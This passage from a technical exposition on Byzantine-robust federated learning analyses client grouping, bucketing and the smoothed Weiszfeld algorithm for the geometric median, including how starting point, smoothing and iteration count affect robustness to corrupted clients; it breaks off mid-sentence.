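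For a model fixed in advance, a group's error is an average of independent terms, so standard inequalities show that it is rarely large. After the first round, however, the model depends on the same training data through the earlier gradients, and also on what the attackers sent. Attackers who know all the data can look for a model at which many honest groups happen to have poor gradients and steer the training towards it. A guarantee that holds at each model with probability 99.9% doesn't rule this out, because it can still fail at some of the infinitely many models they could steer towards.

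Chen and colleagues therefore prove that most groups have accurate gradients at all models at once. They cover the space of models with a fine grid and bound the probability that a group's error is large at any grid point. Between grid points, the gradients change too slowly for a large error to appear. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, so its logarithm adds a term proportional to $d$, which is one reason the theorem needs so many examples per group.

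Once the accurate groups are fixed in this way, it doesn't matter that the attackers switch clients between rounds, because they can spoil at most $q$ groups in any one round and the proof allows for that many.

### Choosing the number of groups for 100 clients

Suppose $q=5$ of $m=100$ clients are corrupted. In the worst case, each corrupted client is in a different group and the bad fraction is $5/k$. Let $e$ be the typical error of an average over all the clients' data with no corruption. A group average uses only $1/k$ of the data, so its typical error is $\sqrt k\,e$, and the guaranteed error bound is $C\sqrt k\,e$. Fewer groups make $\sqrt k$ smaller but $C$ larger. The table ignores groups that are bad by chance and gives $C\sqrt k$ for both constants from the previous section.

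| Groups $k$ | Clients per group | Worst-case bad fraction | $C\sqrt k$, triangle-inequality constant | $C\sqrt k$, sharper Euclidean constant | Corrupted clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 21.1 | 10.0 | 49 |
| 50 | 2 | 10% | 15.9 | 7.1 | 24 |
| 25 | 4 | 20% | 13.3 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 13.4 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | none | none | 4 |

Using 20 groups is about as good as using 25 by the constant that Chen and colleagues use, and slightly better by Minsker's. A larger $k$ helps when some honest groups are bad by chance. If two are, the triangle-inequality figures become 16.4 for 25 groups and 19.4 for 20.

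The last column is a reason for caution, because choosing $k$ requires knowing $q$, and in practice $q$ is a guess. If 10 clients are corrupted rather than the 5 it was set up for, a server with 20 groups has no guarantee, while one that doesn't group has a corrupted fraction of only 10%.

This table is also an unreliable basis for a recommendation because the trade-off in $k$ "may be an artifact of our proof", as Chen and colleagues warn. For high-dimensional models with similar clients, it probably is. Their proof treats the geometric median as no more accurate than a single group average, but the median combines the group averages, so their independent errors largely cancel. Minsker and Strawn's bound shows this for uncorrupted data, since $k$ appears only in its small second term.

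A balance of forces like the one for four honest clients shows the effect of corruption. Suppose the noise is equally large in every direction and there are many more parameters than groups. The honest group averages then all lie at about the same distance $R = \sqrt k\,e$ from the true gradient, in nearly perpendicular directions. If a fraction $\beta$ of the groups pulls in one direction from far away, the median moves a distance $x$ that satisfies

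$$(1-\beta)\frac{x}{\sqrt{R^2+x^2}} = \beta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\beta R}{\sqrt{1-2\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 5/k$ this is $5e/\sqrt{k-10}$. The attackers can move the median by $0.53e$ if the server doesn't group, by $0.79e$ with pairs and by $1.58e$ with groups of five. This ranking is the opposite of the table's. Groups of size $s$ divide $R$ by $\sqrt s$ but multiply the corrupted fraction by $s$, and the second effect is larger.

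So when honest updates differ only through this kind of noise, grouping makes the median worse. Grouping helps when the honest updates are skewed, as in the example with draws of 0 and 10, because then even the exact median of the individual updates is not close to their mean. Averages of several clients' updates are more symmetric, so their median lies closer to the mean. In Minsker and Strawn's analysis, which splits the error in the same way, the size of the groups controls the systematic gap between median and mean, and the number of groups controls the random error.

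### Regrouping at random each round

In federated learning, updates are lopsided mainly because clients hold different data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an extreme example. An odd number of honest clients each send $+1$ or $-1$, and one value has one more client than the other. The mean is close to 0, but the median is the more common value. If the server pairs the clients at random, about half of the pairs average to 0, and the median of the pair averages is also 0.

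Their method, *bucketing*, shuffles the clients in every round, splits them into groups of at most $s$, and passes the group averages to any robust rule. Shuffling reduces the expected squared distance between the averages of honest groups by a factor of $s$. If the groups were fixed and one happened to contain mostly unusual clients, the median would give those clients little weight in every round. Reshuffling sometimes groups them with typical clients, which gives them more influence.

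Random groups give little protection, however, against the worst case, in which each corrupted client spoils a different group. With 100 clients in groups of five, five corrupted clients land in five different groups in 64% of rounds and spoil 4.6 groups on average. Shuffling gives no protection against the attackers that Chen and colleagues assume, because they know the server's random choices and can corrupt one client in each of five groups every round.

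Karimireddy and colleagues tested averaging client updates in groups of two on handwritten digits. In one experiment, 20 honest clients trained on data with some digits much rarer than others. In another, 5 of 25 clients were corrupted, and all 5 copied one honest client's update. This gives that client's data too much influence, even though no client sends an unusual update. The table shows accuracy in percent.

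| Test | Average | Geometric median | Geometric median of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption, similar data | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| No corruption, different data | 98.8 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Copying attack, similar data | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Copying attack, different data | 92.7 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Pairing clients made almost no difference when they had similar data and recovered most of the loss when they didn't, which fits the explanation that grouping corrects lopsidedness. The plain average did best in every row, but the copying attack targets medians. A copied honest update can't move an average far, unlike the large vectors from the first section.

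Their theorem uses much larger groups than their experiments suggest are needed. It sets the group size $s$ to the largest corrupted fraction that the rule can tolerate, divided by the actual fraction. For the geometric median with 5% corruption, this gives groups of nine. The 100 clients then form 12 groups, of which five may be bad, and the triangle-inequality figure is 24, worse than the 21 without grouping. The theorem's error bound depends on the corrupted fraction in the best possible way, but it omits a constant that grows quickly as the fraction of bad groups approaches one half. In the experiments, larger groups made training converge faster, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that $s=2$ could be good enough.

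Bucketing reduces differences between clients only on average over the shuffles. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that in some rounds the shuffle groups similar clients together, so the group averages differ as much as the individual updates did. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper studies a deterministic alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are corrupted, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the paper's experiments, this consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did. But the server has to compare all pairs of updates, which *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) considers too much computation for large-scale training.

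Bucketing is still used as a component and as a baseline. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) compares its own rule with bucketed versions of older ones. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) uses groups of two in image-recognition experiments with 20 honest and 5 Byzantine clients. Pairing these 25 clients produces 13 groups, and up to five of them may contain a Byzantine client. Two more Byzantine clients could corrupt a majority of the groups, whereas the median without pairing tolerates up to 12 corrupted clients. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) counts this as a drawback of bucketing, since pairs can lower the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25.

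For 100 clients with similar data, the server should take the median of the individual updates. If their data differ substantially, averaging random pairs first is a reasonable default, since it still tolerates 24 corrupted clients. Groups of four or five make sense only if the operator has good evidence that pairs are too lopsided and that $q$ is small. Some systems also group clients for privacy, so that the server sees only group averages. In those systems, the privacy protocol may determine the group size.

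## Computing the median with the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm

In the 17th century, Evangelista Torricelli found an exact ruler-and-compass construction for the geometric median of three points. No such construction works in general. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Bajaj that even for five points, no formula made of arithmetic and roots gives the median.

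Gradient descent on the total distance $g(z) = \sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k\rVert$, with weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1, can approximate the geometric median, but $g$ has a kink at every update $w_k$. Along a line through $w_k$, the distance to $w_k$ is V-shaped. Its gradient stays the same size right up to $w_k$ and reverses direction just beyond it, so steps of a fixed size can jump back and forth across the kink. The subgradient method handles kinks by taking ever smaller steps, but its error bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, so ten times the accuracy can take a hundred times as many steps.

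The standard solver dates from a 1937 paper by Endre Weiszfeld. According to *Weiszfeld's Method* (Beck and Sabach, 2015), he wanted to prove a theorem about the median and did not know the word "algorithm". Three other groups reinvented the method between 1958 and 1963. When Harold Kuhn, a member of one of these groups, lectured on it in Budapest, a listener wrote "VAZSONYI" on the blackboard, the name Weiszfeld had since taken.

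### Replacing each distance with a quadratic

A weighted sum of squared distances is easy to minimise, because its lowest point is the weighted average. Weiszfeld's method turns distances into squared distances using a simple inequality. For any distance $d$ and any positive number $\eta$,

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{d^2}{\eta} + \eta\Big) \ge d,$$

with equality when $\eta = d$. The two sides differ by $(d-\eta)^2/2\eta$.

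Pillutla and colleagues give each client its own auxiliary distance $\eta_k$, which may not fall below the smoothing parameter $\nu$. They then minimise

$$G(z,\eta) = \frac12 \sum_k \alpha_k\Big(\frac{\lVert z-w_k\rVert^2}{\eta_k} + \eta_k\Big), \qquad \eta_k \ge \nu,$$

by alternating between two easy problems.

1. Keep $z$ fixed and find the best $\eta$. The answer is $\eta_k = \max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k\rVert)$.
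2. Keep $\eta$ fixed and find the best $z$. Only the squared distances now depend on $z$, so the answer is the average of the updates with weights $\alpha_k/\eta_k$.

These two steps make up one Weiszfeld iteration. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives the original method. A client whose update is ten times as far from the current estimate gets a tenth of the weight, so distant clients influence the estimate no more than near ones.

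Minimising $G$ over $\eta$ gives the smoothed total distance $g_\nu(z)$. It leaves distances above $\nu$ unchanged and replaces a smaller distance $d$ with $d^2/2\nu + \nu/2$, which makes the function smooth at $d = 0$. This raises the total by at most $\nu/2$. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (Kundu, Wynter and colleagues, 2020) derives the same objective, up to scale and an added constant, using a different smoothing technique, the Moreau envelope. The paper sets the smoothing parameter to 0.1 by default, while Pillutla and colleagues use $10^{-6}$.

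### Why an iteration never raises the smoothed total

Each iteration is also a gradient step. Write $L = \sum_k \alpha_k/\eta_k$ and let $z^+$ be the next estimate. The gradient of the smoothed total is

$$\nabla g_\nu(z) = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\eta_k}(z - w_k) = L\,(z - z^+), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z^+ = z - \frac1L \nabla g_\nu(z).$$

The step size $1/L$ is a weighted harmonic mean of the clients' auxiliary distances. The operator has no step size to tune.

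Each iteration lowers the smoothed total $g_\nu$ until it reaches its minimum. With $\eta$ fixed at its values for the current $z$, the quadratic $G$ equals $g_\nu$ at $z$ and is at least $g_\nu$ everywhere. Moving to the minimum of $G$ lowers $G$ by $\lVert\nabla g_\nu(z)\rVert^2/2L$, so it lowers $g_\nu$ by at least that much. The true total can rise slightly, but it never exceeds an earlier value by more than $\nu/2$.

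### The algorithm and its cost

```
input: updates w_1, ..., w_m; weights α_1, ..., α_m that sum to 1;
       smoothing parameter ν > 0; starting point z; iterations T

repeat T times:
    for each client k:
        η_k = max(ν, distance from z to w_k)
        β_k = α_k / η_k
    z = (β_1 w_1 + ... + β_m w_m) / (β_1 + ... + β_m)

return z
```

Each iteration computes $m$ distances and one weighted average, so it takes $O(md)$ time for $d$ parameters. With 100 clients and the digit-recognition network, an ordinary computer goes through the roughly 20 million numbers twice in a fraction of a second. When privacy rules prevent the server from seeing individual updates, the number of messages matters more than the amount of computation.

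The earlier example had four honest clients one unit from the origin and a corrupted client at $(M,0)$, with the median at $(0.577, 0)$. Suppose the algorithm starts at the origin and $M$ is very large. The honest clients get equal weights, and the corrupted client gets a weight $M$ times smaller. Its coordinate is $M$, so it adds as much to the weighted sum as an honest client at $(1,0)$ would, and the first estimate is $(0.25, 0)$. The next four estimates are at 0.376, 0.447, 0.489 and 0.517 on the horizontal axis.

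### When an estimate lands on an update

Without smoothing, the algorithm divides by zero if an estimate coincides with an update. Kuhn proved in 1973 that the original method converges to the median if this never happens. In his example of a failure, six equally weighted client updates are at $(\pm2,0)$, $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, and their median is the origin. From a starting point near $(1.62, 0)$, the first iteration lands exactly on $(1,0)$, and the method cannot continue.

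Kuhn believed that the set of bad starting points was countable. In 1989, Chandrasekaran and Tamir found a counterexample with five client updates that lie in one plane in three-dimensional space, where every point on a circle is a bad start. Brimberg proved in 1995 that Kuhn's claim holds when the updates span the whole space.

A hundred updates cannot span 199,210 dimensions, but this matters little in practice. If the algorithm starts from a weighted average of the updates, as it does in Minsker's description, every later estimate lies in the lower-dimensional space they span, and Brimberg's theorem applies there.

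Vardi and Zhang, in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (2000), removed the exception altogether. When the estimate is at an update $w_k$, their algorithm adds up the pulls of all the other clients, which gives a vector of length $r$. If $r \le \alpha_k$, then $w_k$ is the median and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the usual weighted average $\tilde z$ without client $k$ and moves to

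$$\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha_k}{r}\Big)\tilde z + \frac{\alpha_k}{r}\, w_k.$$

This point has a smaller total distance than $w_k$, so the algorithm never returns to $w_k$. It converges from every starting point if the updates do not all lie on one line.

Beck and Sabach avoid collisions by choosing the starting point carefully. They find the medoid and test whether it is the median. If it isn't, they take one step away from it, to a point where the total distance is smaller than at any update. Later iterations only lower the total, so they can't land on an update. Beck and Sabach prove that, from this starting point, the error in total distance shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. However, finding the medoid of 100 updates requires 4,950 pairwise distances, while each iteration requires only 100 distances. Pillutla and colleagues also doubt that a server limited to secure averages could find the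 medoid.

In practice, the estimate rarely lands exactly on a client's update. It is more likely to come so close that dividing by the distance is numerically unstable. Smoothing solves both problems by capping each client's weight at $\alpha_k/\nu$. An estimate that lands on the wrong update can then leave it, but its first steps are tiny when $\nu$ is small, so the starting point still matters.

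### A guaranteed rate

Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point $z_0$ to the exact median $z^*$. For a starting point in the convex hull of the updates, Pillutla and colleagues prove that after $t$ iterations

$$g(z_t) - g(z^*) \le \frac{2D^2}{\bar\nu\, t} + \frac{\nu}{2},$$

where $\bar\nu$ is the smallest auxiliary distance that the algorithm has used so far. The updates must not all lie on one line.

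The term $\nu/2$ comes from smoothing, and it vanishes if the median is at least $\nu$ away from every update. In that case, smoothing leaves the total at the median unchanged and does not lower it anywhere else, so the exact median also minimises the smoothed total. In the example, the nearest update is 0.42 from the median, so the algorithm converges to the exact median for any $\nu$ up to 0.42.

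The term does not vanish when the median coincides with an update, as happened at $(1,0)$ with three corrupted clients. In that case, the other clients' combined pull was 0.59 times the most one client can exert, so smoothing shifts the median by about $0.59\nu$, which is harmless at $\nu = 10^{-6}$.

In the worst case, the first term is too large to be useful. If one estimate comes within $10^{-6}$ of an update and $D = 1$, the bound after three iterations is about 670,000. But the initial error was at most 1, because moving the estimate changes the total distance by at most the distance moved.

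A tighter bound follows from an inequality that Beck and Sabach proved for the original method and Pillutla and colleagues extended to the smoothed one. Dividing the inequality by $L$ and summing over the iterations replaces the first term with $D^2/(2ht)$, where $h$ is the average step size $1/L$. A single iterate that lands very close to a client update has little effect on this average. If $h$ is about equal to $D$, the first term is about $D/6$ after three iterations.

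These bounds concern the total distance, but an operator cares about the estimate's location. The argument behind the earlier triangle-inequality bound also shows that, for a corrupted fraction $\alpha$, an error of $\epsilon$ in the total distance adds at most $\epsilon/(1-2\alpha)$ to that bound.

### Why three to five iterations are often enough

Pillutla and colleagues paused FedAvg partway through training and computed the median of the clients' parameters with several solvers. The smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm found a good solution in three to five iterations, and its error fell by a roughly constant factor per iteration (linear convergence). Mirror-prox, a general method for nonsmooth optimization problems, converged more slowly.

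Katz had proved in 1974 that the original method converges linearly near a median that is not one of the updates. The reason is visible in the curvature of the total distance. Let $u_k$ be the unit vector from the median towards $w_k$, and let $\beta_k$ be $\alpha_k$ divided by the distance between them. Moving sideways relative to client $k$ bends its distance upwards with curvature $1/\lVert z^*-w_k\rVert$, while moving straight towards or away from the client adds no curvature. The step size $1/L$ would be exactly right if every client contributed its full curvature in every direction. The missing curvature leaves an error behind, and for small errors each iteration multiplies the error by the matrix

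$$J = \frac{\sum_k \beta_k\, u_k u_k^\top}{\sum_k \beta_k}.$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ are the factors by which the error shrinks in different directions. They are nonnegative and sum to 1, so at most one direction can converge slowly. The largest is below 1 unless all the updates lie on one line. In the plane there are two eigenvalues, so one must be at least 1/2. In the example they are 0.73 and 0.27, which is why the estimates approached 0.577 slowly.

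High dimension speeds up convergence. If 100 honest clients differ by independent noise, they lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the median, so the eigenvalues are all about 0.01 and each iteration adds about two correct digits. Convergence is slower if corrupted clients with a share $\rho$ of the weight all pull in one direction from far away. Each iteration then multiplies the error in that direction by about $\rho^2/(1-\rho)^2$, which is 0.11 for 25% of the weight and 0.44 for 40%.

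If the geometric median is one of the updates, the original Weiszfeld algorithm usually still converges linearly. The convergence factor is R/w, where w is the weight of the client whose update is the median, and R is the length of the weighted sum of unit vectors pointing from the median to the other clients' updates. If R = w, convergence is slower than linear.

### Faster methods in theory and in practice

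Longer steps can speed up the algorithm. Ostresh proved in 1978 that the method still converges with steps up to twice as long, provided that estimates landing exactly on a client's update are handled suitably. In the planar example, doubling the steps reduces the worst factor from 0.73 to 0.45. For 100 clients in nearly perpendicular directions, however, the estimate would overshoot each time, and the size of the factor would rise from 0.01 to about 0.98. Beck and Sabach developed an accelerated version whose error bound shrinks as $1/t^2$, but it would save little when the ordinary algorithm needs only three to five iterations.

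The main algorithm of Cohen and colleagues has the best theoretical running time among the methods they compare. It finds a point whose total distance is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the minimum in $O(md\log^3(m/\epsilon))$ time. The algorithm replaces the distances with smooth penalties and makes these sharper in stages. Between stages, the minimum can move quickly in only one direction, so the algorithm finds that direction, searches along it and corrects the rest with gradient steps. The running time of an earlier method in the same family, by Xue and Ye, includes a term proportional to $d^3$, which is about $8 \times 10^{15}$ for the digit-recognition network.

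For 100 clients and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the factor $\log^3(m/\epsilon)$ is about 6,000, before any constants. A few Weiszfeld iterations take far less computation. Pillutla and colleagues call the algorithm with this logarithmic factor a landmark but consider its practical use unclear.

The tolerance is also a poor fit for federated learning because it is relative to the total distance, which includes the distances to corrupted updates. If a client sends an update a billion times farther away, the permitted error becomes roughly a billion times larger, and the server would have to tighten $\epsilon$ to match.

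This problem is worse for Cohen and colleagues' second algorithm, because it runs in $O(d/\epsilon^2)$ time. It processes randomly chosen updates one at a time, which is useful when there are very many updates and a rough answer is enough. An R package listed on R-universe computes the median with a related method that averages the estimates from such steps. There is little reason to use either method on a server with 100 updates.

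For large models, the number of parameters $d$ is the bigger obstacle. With a billion parameters stored in four bytes each, 100 updates take up 400 gigabytes. Acharya and colleagues reduce the work by taking the median over only one block of coordinates at a time.

Another option is to train fewer parameters. In *FedReFT*, Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2025) fine-tune LLaMA language models by training small matrices that adjust the model's internal representations. In their tests on a three-billion-parameter model, the main version of the method trains 1.4 million to 11 million parameters, at most 0.34% of the total. The ordinary Weiszfeld algorithm is practical at that size, and they use it without a special solver for large models.

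Their server computes a separate median for each client from all the other clients' updates, and the client mixes the result with its own parameters. This multiplies the work by the number of clients. The server also takes the median of each matrix separately, which generally gives a different result from the median of the whole update, because a client can be close to the others in one matrix and far from them in another, and so receive a different weight in each.

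## Choosing the starting point, smoothing and number of iterations

The exact geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, but servers approximate it by running a few Weiszfeld iterations and taking the last estimate. Whether this approximation is as robust depends mostly on the starting point. If the solver starts from the plain average and runs a fixed number of iterations, its breakdown point is only $1/n$, the same as the average's.

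### Absolute and relative error

A solver can guarantee an absolute accuracy in the total distance, $g(\hat z) \le g(z^*) + \varepsilon$, or a relative one, $g(\hat z) \le (1+\gamma)\,g(z^*)$. These guarantees are very different when a corrupted client is present.

An absolute error of $\varepsilon$ adds the $\varepsilon/(1-2\alpha)$ from the previous section to the distance bound, so it has little effect when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the spread of the honest updates. In the loss bound of Pillutla and colleagues, for example, the solver's error turns $4R^2$ into $4R^2 + \varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the distance from the best model to the farthest honest one. An error of $R/5$ raises this bound by 1%, so the server doesn't need to compute the median to many digits.

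For a relative error $\gamma$, Chen and colleagues prove that the extra term is at most $\gamma/(1-2\alpha)$ times the length of the longest vector, which a corrupted client controls. In the earlier five-client example, a corrupted client is at $(M,0)$ and the median is at $(0.577, 0)$. With $M = 1{,}000$, the smallest total distance is about 1,004, and a solver accurate to within 1% of it may return $(4.5, 0)$. With $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, it may return a point 3,300 units from the median.

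Chen and colleagues therefore have the server discard group averages longer than a threshold before it computes the median. They make the threshold proportional to the number of parameters $d$, so that honest groups almost always pass, and set $\gamma = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The extra error is then of order $d/N$, too small to affect their final result. A small $\gamma$ is needed because the threshold is very loose. For the digit network, a threshold of exactly $d$ admits vectors of length 199,210, while an error of 1 in every parameter has a length of only 446.

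### Starting from the average

The average seems a natural starting point, because the server can already compute it and it lies in the convex hull of the updates, as the convergence theorem of Pillutla and colleagues requires. The table shows the solver's horizontal coordinate in the five-client example, starting from the average and from the origin.

| Iterations | From the average, $M = 1{,}000$ | From the average, $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ | From the origin, either $M$ |
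|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 58,800 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 15,400 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 3,900 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

After three iterations starting from the average, the error is still proportional to $M$. Ten iterations are enough for $M = 1{,}000{,}000$, but if the attacker sends $M = 10^{12}$, the error is still about 240,000 units.

From far away, the honest clients look like a single point. Suppose they hold a share $1-\alpha$ of the weight at that point, the corrupted clients hold $\alpha$ at distance $M$, and the estimate lies between them at distance $x$ from the honest clients. The next iteration gives the two sides weights of $(1-\alpha)/x$ and $\alpha/(M-x)$. Working out the new average shows that each iteration multiplies the ratio $x/(M-x)$ by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. At the plain average, the ratio is already $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so after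 $t$ iterations

$$\frac{x_t}{M - x_t} = \Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{t+1}.$$

With one corrupted client in five, this gives $M/5$, $M/17$, $M/65$ and $M/257$, which match the table. The error shrinks quickly, but for any fixed number of iterations an attacker can make it as large as desired by increasing $M$.

The formula also shows why a corrupted share close to one half is so dangerous here, since the ratio then hardly shrinks. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) lists a weighted geometric median that two attackers can break if the solver runs ten iterations, but not if it runs to convergence.

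A corrupted client can have a small final weight and still dominate the estimate. Pillutla and colleagues plotted the weights after the solver converged, and corrupted clients got less weight than in a plain average. With $M = 1{,}000$ and the average as the starting point, the corrupted client's weight also falls, from 20% to 0.39% by the third iteration. But the client still contributes $0.0039 \times 1{,}000 = 3.9$, which is nearly all of the estimate.

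### Starting from the previous model

The server can instead start from the model it sent out at the beginning of the round, which is the zero vector if clients send changes to the model. This starting point needs no computation, and the round's corrupted updates can't affect it. It may lie outside the convex hull of the updates, but every later estimate lies inside because each iteration produces a weighted average of the updates.

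Measured from the current estimate $z$, client $k$ adds the vector

$$\alpha_k\,\frac{w_k - z}{\max(\nu, \lVert w_k - z\rVert)}$$

to the numerator of the next step. Its length is at most $\alpha_k$, however far away the client is. The denominator contains the honest clients' weights, which don't depend on $M$. This is why the estimates from the origin are the same for both values of $M$.

This argument gives a guarantee for any number of iterations. Suppose $\alpha < 1/2$, $\nu \le r$, and updates with at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight lie within $r$ of a point $c$. Let $D_t$ be the distance from $c$ to the estimate after $t$ iterations.

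1. The updates near $c$ are at most $D_t + r$ from the estimate, so their weights in the next iteration sum to at least $(1-\alpha)/(D_t + r)$.
2. The other updates add vectors with a combined length of at most $\alpha$.
3. Together these give $D_{t+1} \le \max\Big(D_t,\ \dfrac{r + \alpha D_t}{1-\alpha}\Big)$.
4. If $D_t$ is at least $r/(1-2\alpha)$, the second term is no larger than $D_t$, so the distance cannot grow. If $D_t$ is smaller, the next distance cannot exceed $r/(1-2\alpha)$.

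Hence $D_t \le \max\big(D_0,\ r/(1-2\alpha)\big)$ for every $t$. If a quarter of the weight is corrupted, the estimate's distance from $c$ never exceeds the larger of $2r$ and its initial value. The truncated solver therefore tolerates any corrupted minority, even with only one iteration.

With a fixed number of iterations, the estimate stays bounded even when a majority of the updates are corrupted. This is no real advantage, because the estimate is bounded partly by not fully following the data, as with the server that always outputs zero. For the same reason, it may stop short of the honest updates or overshoot them. If the honest updates nearly agree and all corrupted ones lie far away in one direction, each iteration multiplies the error by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The table gives the error after three iterations.

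| Corrupted share | From the average, as a share of the attacker's distance | From the previous model, as a share of the honest update's length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 40% | 16% | 30% |

The percentages for the average are smaller, but they are percentages of a distance that the attacker chooses.

If the server can see individual updates, it can also start from their coordinatewise median. In each coordinate, this point lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Its distance from $c$ is therefore at most $r$ times the square root of the number of honest clients, or $8.7r$ for 75 honest clients. This starting point adapts to the current round's updates, but it requires an honest majority by number of clients as well as by weight.

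The server should never start from a client's update. With 100 equally weighted clients and $\nu = 10^{-6}$, three iterations move the estimate at most about 0.97 units from that update, even if the other 99 updates all lie in the same direction. If the starting update comes from an attacker and is a million units from the others, the server effectively adopts it.

### A smoothing parameter that is too small

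The previous model can also equal a client's update, because a corrupted client, or an honest one whose training program has crashed, can return the model unchanged. The solver then starts at that client's update and, if $\nu$ is tiny, moves away from it only in tiny steps.

Suppose 90 of 100 clients send nearly the same change, of length 1, and the other ten return the model unchanged. The exact median is close to the change the 90 clients sent. If the algorithm starts from the previous model with $\nu = 10^{-6}$, its first three estimates move only 0.0009%, 0.008% and 0.07% of the way there. The result satisfies the bound above, but it is so close to the previous model that training has practically stopped.

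With $\nu = 0.1$, the first three estimates cover 47%, 89% and 99% of the way. So the server needs a larger $\nu$, many more iterations, or Vardi and Zhang's correction, though it has to implement the correction as a special case.

Setting the smoothing parameter $\nu$ above the $10^{-6}$ that Pillutla and colleagues used reduces accuracy only slightly. Smoothing adds at most $\nu/(2(1-2\alpha))$ to the distance bound, and this term equals $\nu$ when a quarter of the weight is corrupted ($\alpha = 1/4$).

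### A smoothing parameter that is too large

If $\nu$ is larger than the distance between any two updates, the solver divides every client's weight by the same number $\nu$. The first iteration then returns the plain weighted average, and later iterations don't change it. The table shows the converged result for the five-client example with $M = 1{,}000$.

| $\nu$ | Horizontal coordinate of the result |
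|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.577 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 800 or more | 200, the average |

At $\nu = 1$, the result is closer to the honest average than the exact median is. Honest clients within a distance of 1 from the result pull on it in proportion to their distance, as in an average, while the corrupted client's pull is still at most 1. This compromise is useful when $\nu$ is close to the spread of the honest updates.

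For larger values of $\nu$, the corrupted client gains influence. When all honest updates are within $\nu$ of the estimate and the corrupted ones are farther away, the corrupted updates shift the result from the honest average by $\alpha\nu/(1-\alpha)$, which is $\nu/4$ in the example. This shift does not depend on $M$, so a fixed $\nu$ never lowers the breakdown point, but a large $\nu$ can still make the guarantee useless.

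The server should not set $\nu$ from the average or largest distance in the current round, because a corrupted client could then raise $\nu$ by moving its own update farther away, and the shift would again grow with $M$.

A sensible $\nu$ also depends on the stage of training. Honest updates usually get shorter as the clients' step size falls, so a value that was small in the first round may turn the median into an average by the thousandth. Kundu and colleagues' default of 0.1 could be too large or too small, depending on the model. A reasonable choice is a tenth of the length of a typical honest update. The operator can measure that length in trial runs with trusted clients, then reduce $\nu$ as the clients' step size falls.

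### How many iterations to run

Pillutla and colleagues tested different iteration budgets on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. They trained a linear model to recognise 62 characters, with 1,000 writers as the clients. Smaller budgets made training faster when there was little corruption, but larger budgets worked better when corruption was heavy. They used three iterations elsewhere in the paper as a compromise.

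This result is partly due to how they measured speed. They counted calls to the secure averaging protocol, and each Weiszfeld iteration needs one call, so a round of RFA with three iterations uses three times as many calls as a round of FedAvg. When they counted rounds of training instead, the two methods performed the same at low corruption. A server that sees the individual updates doesn't need a call for each iteration, because it only repeats a calculation on vectors it already has, so the experiment gives it little reason to stop at three.

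Their main attack, which reverses the sign of the average, also doesn't test how well a truncated solver handles very distant updates. If honest clients' parameters nearly agree and a quarter of the weight is corrupted, each corrupted client has to send about $-7$ times those parameters, which puts it only eight times the model's length from the honest clients. By the formula above, even a solver that started from the average would be off by only 10% of the model's length after three iterations. An attacker who sent something a million times larger would cause a far larger error. Their algorithm takes the starting point as an input, but they don't specify it in their description of the experiments.

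Other researchers have nevertheless copied the setting of three iterations. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) used it for RFA when comparing aggregation rules on image-recognition tasks with five to seven clients, two of them Byzantine. The paper's description of RFA also does not specify the starting point. Most of the rules tested failed against one attack in which the Byzantine clients send ten times the average honest gradient.

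Stopping the solver early could greatly affect the result of such a test. Suppose two of five clients are Byzantine and the honest gradients nearly agree. The exact median would return the honest gradient, but after three iterations a solver that starts from the average returns about 2.5 times that gradient, and one that starts from zero returns about 1.26 times it. If a benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the starting point, it is therefore unclear whether its results reflect the geometric median or an unfinished calculation.

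### When to stop

A fixed number of iterations is simple, but it cannot adapt to a difficult round. Pillutla and colleagues also stop when an iteration improves the smoothed total distance by less than one part in a million. This relative criterion has the same weakness as a relative error guarantee. In the five-client example with $M = 10^{12}$, a solver that starts from the average and has no iteration limit stops after 11 iterations, about 60,000 units from the origin. With a limit of three iterations, the criterion rarely matters.

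A better measure is the *net pull*, the length of the weighted sum of the clients' pulls at the current estimate. It is zero at the exact median and never exceeds 1. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because it equals the length of the solver's next step times $\sum_k \alpha_k/\eta_k$, the sum of the weights in that step.

Minsker's balance of forces turns the net pull into a guarantee. If it equals $p$, the estimate lies within

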